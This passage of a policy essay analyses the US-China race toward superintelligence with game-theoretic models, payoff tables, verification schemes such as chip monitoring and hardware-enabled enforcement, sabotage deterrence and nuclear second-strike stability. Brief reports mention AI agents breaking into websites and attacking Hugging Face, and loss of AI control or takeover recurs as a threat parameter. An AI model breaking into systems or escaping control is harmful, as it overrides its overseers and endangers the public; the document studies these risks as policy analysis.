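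Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until the US and China can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each country knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Their model assumes that both countries assess the risks identically, so it doesn't cover the case where only one is worried.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

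The parameter c combines how bad a catastrophe would be with how likely it is, and people mostly argue about the likelihood. To separate the two, suppose that if both countries refrain from building superintelligence, each gets 0. If one builds it and keeps control, the builder gains 1 and its rival loses 1. But with probability p the system escapes control and both lose D. Racing alone then yields (1 − p) − pD on average. This is more than 0, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, only if p is below 1/(1 + D).

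| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with the gain from winning | Chance of catastrophe above which the game is a trust dilemma |
|---|---|
| Equally large | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 19 times as large | 5% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

The loss from being beaten does not appear in this formula, because a country deciding whether to race alone is not in danger of being beaten. So if a Chinese victory would be terrible, that raises the trust threshold but does not make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose p is 15 per cent and D is 9. If being beaten is a loss of 1, a country should restrain itself when it thinks the other is at least 63 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold rises to 89 per cent if being beaten is as bad as a catastrophe, and few governments have ever trusted a rival that much.

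### Danger on the racers' own assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the premises of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, know this and care most about survival. They argue that these same premises make the race extremely dangerous.

A system that could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that the system's advantage could be decisive only if its abilities grew very fast, since rivals would otherwise keep up, and that fast growth would also make it hardest to control. A rival that expected to end up at the winner's mercy would have reason to attack before the project was finished. An attack is unlikely only if the rival doesn't understand the stakes, doesn't find out about the project,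 or thinks it can win the race itself. But if the rival can win, racing no longer guarantees safety.

In terms of the formula above, Katzke and Futerman claim that D grows with the gain from winning. This is a good answer to anyone who treats superintelligence as both an irresistible weapon and an ordinary product-safety problem. But it doesn't establish p, the probability of loss of control, on which they take no position. If p were one in a thousand, D would have to be 999 times the gain from winning before loss of control alone produced a trust dilemma.

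Their third danger, after war and loss of control, is that a successful project would concentrate so much power at home that American democracy might not survive. That would seriously harm citizens, but it may not deter the leaders who would hold the power. The prospect of concentrating power at home also seems unlikely to deter the Chinese Communist Party.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the payoffs they think advocates of racing assume. They revise these payoffs to account first for the dangers of racing and then for how much the winner would gain.

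| Outcome for a country | As advocates see it | With greater dangers | With a smaller prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They give mutual racing a lower value because they count five separate dangers: a takeover by AI, misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, disruptions that accumulate until society collapses, and the gradual handover of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of control would remove only the first. If the five were independent and each had only a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would still be about 23 per cent.

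They lower the value of racing alone because a country might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, well short of what it would take to keep out a determined foreign government.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with the payoffs in the last column, racing is still never worse than restraint. Both are worth 3 if the other country restrains itself, and racing is worth 1 rather than 0 if the other country races. Restraint is therefore as good as racing only if a country is certain that its rival will restrain itself. But the table understates their argument. They say that most of the dangers exist even when only one country races, yet they deduct a point for those dangers only when both do. If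 we also deduct a point from each country when only one races, racing alone is worth 2 and restraining alone −1. The game is then a proper trust dilemma, in which restraint is the better choice if the probability that the rival will restrain itself is above 2/3. They ask readers to take only the order of the payoffs from the table, but here a difference of one point changes that order.

They are more persuasive when they argue that the other side's behaviour isn't fixed. In 2025 they saw little government investment in the most advanced AI, researchers still moving between countries, and many leading models open for anyone to download. They concluded that no race to AGI had begun, and that a country which raced to beat China might persuade China to start. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race anyway.

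### When the leader holds back and the laggard races

So far the two countries have been identical. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one be ahead. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
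- The cost of losing control, C, measures how bad a catastrophe would be as a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far the outcome depends on something other than the gap.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that restrains itself and wins has none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a one in ten chance of such a disaster. Nobody has measured the risk, so the figure is a judgement about those surveys.

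The main difference from the RAND model is that the danger depends only on how the winner behaved. A country that restrains itself therefore makes the world safer whenever it wins, so restraint can benefit it even if its rival races.

In this example, the lead is 0.2, σ is 0.1, W is 1 and C is 2. If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2/0.1)), or 88 per cent. A country that races gives up 0.15 of safety for speed, which has the same effect as 0.15 of extra capability. If only the laggard races, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's chance falls to 62 per cent. If only the leader races, the lead grows to 0.35 and the leader's chance rises to 97 per cent.

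A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. Winning by racing is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, and losing to a country that raced is worth −0.15 × 2 = −0.3. If the leader restrains itself and the laggard races, the leader therefore gets 0.62 × 1 − 0.38 × 0.3 = 0.51 on average, and the laggard gets 0.38 × 0.55 = 0.21. The other outcomes follow in the same way, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Laggard restrains | Laggard races |
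|---|---|---|
| Leader restrains | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by holding back, and the laggard by racing, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, the leader holds back and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

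The laggard prefers this result to mutual restraint, so this is not a security dilemma. Assurances would not help, since the laggard can already count on the leader to hold back. The laggard would hold back only if C were at least (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))P − 1, or about 3.6, where P is the leader's 88 per cent. The leader could try to make losing less bad for the laggard. If the laggard expected to get 35 per cent of the value of a win even when it lost safely, W would be 0.65 and its threshold would fall to just below 2, so both would hold back. But a promise to share after winning would face a commitment problem.

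The same formulas give different games at other leads:

| Lead | Both race | In between | Both restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: trust dilemma | C above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: trust dilemma | C above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: only the laggard races | C above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" for the situation in which both sides race and "Safe Harmony" for the one in which both hold back. Preemption is not always a Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and C at 1, the leader would hold back if the laggard did. The leader races only because the laggard will, and both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

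If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good, the countries face a trust dilemma when they are level, a race when one leads by 0.1, and Subversion when one leads by 0.2. Identifying which game the United States and China are playing therefore requires estimates of both the danger and the size of the lead.

More uncertainty (σ) makes restraint easier. In the worked case, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the laggard's threshold from 3.6 to 1.6, so both countries hold back. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But somebody always wins in their formula, so σ seems to represent the role of luck in who wins. A country gains less by rushing when luck plays a larger role.

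More importantly, when both countries "pause" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. That country is usually the leader, so the leader loses little by pausing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that slows down gives up its lead. A ban that permanently stopped both countries would take away the leader's 88 per cent chance of a safe win. This model therefore supports careful development more clearly than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues argue for.

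### Laggards that gamble

In practice, a country can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two countries that gain knowledge randomly over time. In each period, a country can deploy its most powerful version of the technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a country's payoff by e, called enmity, which is always less than 1.

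In a simplified case, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 39 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of losing anyway. If the laggard counts a disaster as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of e, its expected harm is 0.11 + 0.5e from deploying and e from waiting, so it deploys if e is above 0.22. If its technology is weaker and offers only a 9 per cent chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, it deploys only if e is above 0.55.

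In the full model, Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard gambles only if enmity is high and its inferior technology works fairly well. In that case, a close race is safer than an unequal one, because a laggard that catches up can get the same performance from technology it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly behind, it waits, and an unequal race is safer.

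This complicates policies meant to keep China behind, such as the limits on chip exports that the United States tightened in 2022. Such policies might push China far enough behind that it gives up, or leave it just close enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to adjust the gap based on their result. They are more confident about reducing enmity, because doing so never increases the danger in their model.

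They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with e at 0.3, if the countries' most powerful versions carry more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, neither country deploys anything while one is ahead. Once the risk falls below about 17 per cent, both deploy those versions at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21 per cent to 16 can therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

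### The case for racing

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." He and others who share this view fear that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could dominate the world permanently. That same year, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority," as Katzke and Futerman note.

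Someone can rationally think a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with W at 1, this amounts to setting C to zero, so that a country cares only about its chance of winning safely. This view supports racing in a close contest, and in the worked case both countries race. But a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would hold back, because it would probably win anyway and racing would add a 15 per cent chance of ruining its victory.

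A simpler argument is that the risk is low, and none of the models refutes it. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good but has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma under the formula above. In the worked case of Roussel and colleagues' model, cutting the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent raises the laggard's threshold from 3.6 to 5.9.

Advocates also doubt that delay would make AI much safer, because researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to control them, and those systems might do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. They add that much safety work tests whether a system is dangerous, which is useful only if somebody can then stop development.

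In most of these models, racing is the best response to a rival that will race whatever happens. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in 2025 that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute pointed out that the head of Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call for a ban.

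*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether speed itself is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that competition already makes companies cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems improve. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely in a race that each side thinks it must win.

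James Fearon, in the same collection, questions how much the winner would gain. According to the editors' summary, he thinks AGI will neither let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one blow nor give it a perfect defence against them. The tasks are too complex, nobody can test them realistically, and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys. He also thinks that even a country with an overwhelming economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and help others undermine societies from within.

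If Fearon is right, W is well below 1, and losing the race would be a setback that a nuclear power could survive. That weakens the case for racing more than any argument about loss of control does, because it also applies to people who think the risk of losing control is low. It also weakens Katzke and Futerman's case, because a rival that still had its deterrent would have less reason to start a war. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack first.

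### What Washington and Beijing believe

Showing that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma would require evidence that each government would race even if it were sure the other would not. The case for a trust dilemma would require evidence that both governments think a catastrophe is likely and bad enough to outweigh the benefits of winning alone, and that each knows the other thinks so.

Convincing only one government of the danger is not enough. Suppose the two countries are level in Roussel and colleagues' model, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, and one government puts C at 10 while the other puts it at 1. The government with the higher C holds back whatever its rival does, and the other races. Persuading only Washington could therefore lead the United States to hold back while China races, which is the outcome opponents of a pause predict.

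The official evidence mostly suggests that Washington is inclined to race. A commission that advises Congress recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. President Trump has since rejected a slowdown. But these statements, like Bob Work's remark about autonomous weapons, are consistent with either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a problem of trust. In late 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought that American policy still aimed at a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

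Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the safety institutes that several governments set up, and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence comes mostly from Western countries, and much of it concerns the public rather than policymakers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so concern in Washington has not risen steadily. China did join the United States and 26 other countries in signing the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but committed neither China nor the United States to slow down.

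There is less evidence about Beijing, and it doesn't point clearly towards a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese public rhetoric nor the available investment evidence supported the view that China was racing to AGI. Abraham and colleagues note that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. Alibaba's roadmap is some evidence of a race, though the company's plans are not necessarily the state's.

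If China is not racing to build AGI, its leaders may fear losing control of it, or they may doubt that it is near or would be decisive. In the second case, their restraint doesn't show how they would weigh a decisive prize against a catastrophe, and they might start racing if they changed their minds about the prize. This complicates efforts to create the common knowledge that Abraham and colleagues call for. The most vivid warnings describe a system powerful enough to overwhelm any government, and a government that believes them may also want to own such a system.

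## How the United States and China could check each other's restraint

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. Since then they have agreed to warn each other of serious AI accidents, and American officials say the two presidents also want a human involved in every major military operation. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become. Even if both would rather hold back together, each would need to verify the other's restraint, and an inspection thorough enough to do that might also reveal secrets.

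### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At the 2023 talks in Woodside, California, President Xi Jinping seemed serious about an emergency line for AI. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to develop the idea. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to chip exports. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap."

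A country that only wanted to keep its rival behind would propose the same limits as a country that feared a disaster. China had reason to suspect the first motive, because the United States was already restricting its access to chips. Distrust can therefore block an agreement that would serve both sides. But distrust may not fully explain what happened in Geneva. Sullivan added that Chinese officials found loss of control a bit abstract, so the two sides may have shared little fear of it.

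Many people in the American AI world are suspicious too, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They can't believe China isn't focused on AGI, and wonder whether its emphasis on practical uses is "a fake out." Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. If he is right, China's slower pace doesn't show whether it would hold back if it had the computing power to race.

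In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the wording in the White House's account at the time. Under the White House's wording, a country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. Both countries also gave up little by making the promise, since neither president had an obvious reason to hand the decision to a machine. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something.

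He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments because it could break into computer systems. In May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides particularly wanted to keep such models away from non-state actors. This is the easiest subject for them, because both lose if criminals obtain a powerful model and neither has to slow its own research to prevent it.

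China and the United States held their first round of dialogue on AI in September as part of trade consultations in the US, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

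In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said what the United States expected from the next summit. He wanted the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and to guard against "a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), lists no specific agreement on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

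American officials claimed more. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The written statements from the talks did not include this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

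The public evidence indicates that the United States and China share a principle and have promised to keep talking, but it does not show an agreement that either side could enforce. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Gilad Abiri's 2026 commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

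Disputes over chips still make cooperation harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Bessent defended America's technological lead as the best protection against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules. Washington regards the restrictions as protection, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. But China did not retaliate immediately, and on 24 November it extended a pause on its own mineral export curbs, so mutual fear doesn't always lead to rapid escalation.

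### A warning line for accidents

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on incidents with serious physical or economic effects, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

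The channel could stop a government from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack, but a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also call it an accident. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes technical records the victim can check. Those records might reveal how the sender's systems work, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

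Two countries could promptly report every accident through a perfect channel and still race to build more dangerous systems. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be nearly the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

### How much inspectors need to see

Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation on superintelligence is achievable because the race is a trust dilemma. If they are right, even imperfect inspections can help. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is showing restraint, and will hold back only if that chance is at least two thirds. If a restrained rival always passes an inspection and a racing one passes half the time, a pass raises the country's estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, which is just enough.

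They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, being deceived once could be fatal, which raises the trust threshold and makes the inspectors' task harder too. At a threshold of 89 per cent, inspectors would have to catch about 88 per cent of cheats.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, inspection also has to remove the gain from cheating. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, mutual racing 2 and racing alone 4.5. A country caught cheating early ends up with 2, because its rival starts racing too. Cheating then brings no gain on average if inspectors catch it at least 20 per cent of the time. If racing alone is worth 8, they have to catch it at least two-thirds of the time.

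Inspections that thorough may reveal too many secrets. If losing those secrets lowers the inspected country's payoff by 2.5, restraint under inspection is worth only 1.5, and the country would rather race and get 2. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that many possible arms agreements fail because the monitoring that would expose cheating would also leave an honest country too vulnerable. American and Soviet negotiators partly avoided this problem in the 1970s by limiting things that satellites could count, such as missile silos, so neither country had to show the other the inside of a warhead.

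AI makes the trade-off between verification and security worse in one respect. Inspectors can examine a missile without acquiring it, but anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model. Details of a data centre's defences would also help a saboteur. Counting the chips in a building would reveal much less to a rival, but inspectors would also learn less about what the chips are doing.

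Revealing some information could increase the danger even if nobody stole anything. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models competitors who can cut safety to improve their chances of winning. It compares races in which capabilities are unknown to everybody, known only to their owners, or public. Races in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities can reduce the danger if the competitors turn out to be far apart, since neither gains much from cutting safety. But it can increase the danger if they turn out to be close, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had also found.

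Suppose, in an invented example, that competitors run a 10 per cent risk of disaster if they know nothing about each other, 20 per cent if they learn that they are close, and 2 per cent if they learn that they are far apart. Openness then lowers the average risk to 7.4 per cent if there is a 30 per cent chance that they are close, but raises it to 12.8 per cent if the chance is 60 per cent. The break-even point is a chance of about 44 per cent. It is uncertain which side of that point the United States and China are on. McGuire thinks China is close enough to hope to catch up, while Remler says that some leading Chinese developers doubt they ever will.

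Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by reporting whether a country is keeping to a limit, without saying how close it is to its rival. Each government would then have to rely on the inspectors' judgement, as rival companies must rely on METR's.

### Counting chips and sampling what they do

Training an advanced model takes very large numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. Governments could therefore start by recording who buys the chips and where they go, then check that they are still there. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites because of their size, power supply and cooling. These checks show how much computing a country could do but not how it uses the chips.

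In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI chips have been used in training. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it holds in memory. The chips' owner would keep a record of how it trained each model, and inspectors would test whether the fingerprints from a sample of chips match the declared training. Large training runs occupy many chips for a long time, so inspectors don't have to examine every chip.

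If 1 per cent of the chips have worked on a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. If only 0.1 per cent have, the figure falls to 26 per cent. Sampling is therefore much more reliable for finding big violations than small ones, which it will often miss. It also cannot detect violations on chips that nobody declared.

China's computing supply shows how large that gap might be. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated before the new American rules that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Inspectors who visited only data centres in China would miss the rented computing. A forbidden project that needed all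 of China's advanced computing for one month would take about 14 months on the smuggled chips alone, or about seven if better training methods halved the computing needed.

Export restrictions could make monitoring harder in the long run if they lead China to make more of its own chips. American suppliers and foreign data centres keep records that give some information about China's computing, but no such records exist abroad for chips China makes for itself. Bessent says China is ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best American chips it can legally buy, while it tries to build its own supply.

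Chip monitoring mainly reduces each country's doubt about what the other is doing, and it also shortens the time it takes to detect a violation. It does not make winning less attractive, and it offers little protection against dangerous advances that need only modest computing power.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Inspectors find a violation after it has started, but chips could also be designed to block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adding a second processor to check whether a task complies with a set of rules, and sealing both processors in an enclosure that protects them from tampering. Governments could use this equipment to prove how their chips had been used, then decide for themselves what to do about violations. In the stricter version, the chips would block forbidden work automatically, and the parties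 to the agreement would jointly sign any change to the rules.

According to a game-theoretic analysis in the same work, an agreement covering all the relevant chips could remain stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want and how likely catastrophe is. As a simpler illustration with invented numbers, suppose a country values complete victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and the agreement guarantees it 0.5. If the country breaks the agreement, a race follows. The race ends in catastrophe, which the country values at −D, with probability r. Otherwise the country wins with probability q. Breaking the agreement is worth (1 − r)q − rD on average, so the country should stay in it when r is at least (q − 0.5)/(q + D).

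| Chance of winning after breaking out | Lowest risk that keeps the country in, if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good | If it is nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 1% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 95% | 23% | 5% |

The agreement is weakest when one country is confident of winning. Enforcement in hardware can reduce that confidence, because a government that wants to cheat must defeat the enclosures or obtain other chips, which gives its rival time to respond. If this lowers the government's chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent, and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the risk of catastrophe needed to keep it in the agreement falls from 3 to 1 per cent.

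Chips that can confirm a task was within agreed limits could reduce the temptation to cheat and the doubt about whether the other side is cheating. They would also reveal less than human inspections, because they could check the task without disclosing the model. But existing chips lack these features, and both governments would have to decide what to do with millions of them. Someone would also have to write rules for recognising dangerous tasks.

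Distrust could then shift from laboratories to chips. A hostile government could exploit a chip that can refuse work if it found a way to control it, perhaps during a war. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied installing. Open designs and joint control over rule changes would help, but each country would still need to check that the factories had followed the designs. If the chips became standard before governments had agreed on how to share control, each side might have a new reason to fear the other.

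### Technology in return for restraint

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return they could expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the agency that carries out those inspections, examines knowledge sharing as a way to prevent dangerous technology races. A country that expects some of a technology's benefits even if it loses the race has less reason to take risks to win.

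But sharing the benefits of AI is different from sharing the ability to build it. In the worked case of Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader holds back and the laggard races. Three kinds of offer change this in different ways:

| What the countries share | Result |
|---|---|
| 35% of the value of victory, with the lead unchanged | Both hold back |
| Know-how that halves the lead, but none of the prize | Both race |
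| Both of these | A trust dilemma, in which both may hold back or race |

Sharing the benefits of AI with a rival that is behind makes losing the race easier for it to accept, but sharing the training methods makes it more likely to win, so a cautious leader feels that it has to race as well. A government that wanted to share only the benefits might offer income, medical discoveries or supervised access to a finished model, while keeping the training methods to itself.

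Keeping peaceful and military uses apart can be difficult. India built its first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI has even more uses than a reactor, and supervised access to a model can help a rival imitate it. The White House has accused Chinese companies and others of using access to American systems to copy them on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this.

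A promise to share after winning also faces the commitment problem. Sharing in small stages during development would help, with each stage depending on evidence of restraint so far. The United States currently gets no such restraint in return for its chip exports. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only "older chips," and China's weak demand for the H200 suggests that offering them would secure little restraint. Staged sharing reduces the fear of losing, but each country would still need inspections to know whether the other was keeping its side of the bargain.

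### Threatening to sabotage the winner

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a harsher way to deter a race. If one country tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think that the major powers are already in this position. (Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. After the Shenzhen summit he published an essay warning about humanity losing control over AI, as VOA reported.)

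This proposal lowers the reward for racing alone, so neither country has to trust the other. In the earlier example, a country gets 4 from mutual restraint and 8 from racing alone. If successful sabotage would leave it with 2, a two in three chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. If racing alone were worth 20, the chance would have to be at least 89 per cent. The threat of sabotage therefore has to be more reliable when a country expects superintelligence to be more decisive.

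Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments stabilise the situation by making clear how they would escalate, and that companies help by building data centres far from cities. Katzke and Futerman see the same threat of attack mainly as a danger of racing. Both accounts can be right, because a threat that deters most of the time may still lead to war when it fails.

Critics mainly question whether a rival could detect the project in time, as Jason Ross Arnold does in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government can photograph a new data centre, but an improved training method or an AI that has taken over most of a company's research may leave no outward sign. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research, and a foreign intelligence service would have to gather the same kind of evidence without the company's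 cooperation.

Poor observation also leads to attacks on countries that have kept their word. Suppose 5 per cent of projects are real attempts at dominance, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90 per cent of those and for 5 per cent of the others. Slightly more than half of their alarms would be false. A government that acts on every alarm will therefore often attack a rival that was holding back, but if it waits for better evidence, it may be too late to stop a real attempt.

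*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a government trying to stop a rival's AI project has to strike before the project succeeds, and it can't be sure that the strike will work. If the target has copied its model weights to another site, destroying a data centre may delay the project without ending it.

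The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder. A government that expects sabotage has reason to fortify its data centres and hide them, even from inspectors who might have confirmed its restraint. Its rival then sees less and has more reason to suspect that it is racing. Monitoring that both governments agreed to could reduce that suspicion, but it would have to show what the chips were doing without showing an attacker how to destroy them.

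## AI and the fear of a nuclear first strike

In a nuclear war between the United States and either China or Russia, both sides would lose almost everything. Their strong shared interest in avoiding one does not free them from a security dilemma. The usual explanation for the peace between them is that each could destroy the other even after being attacked. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called this ability, known as a secure second strike, the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. While both sides have it, striking first is suicidal. AI could endanger the peace by making leaders doubt that they could still retaliate, even if nobody wants a war.

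Countries protect their second-strike forces in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that can move and hide. Lalwani described three ways to defeat such forces. An attacker could find and destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that stop the missiles launched in reply. A government might want any of these abilities only to limit the damage if war came anyway, but its rival could not be sure of that.

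### How fear can make striking pay

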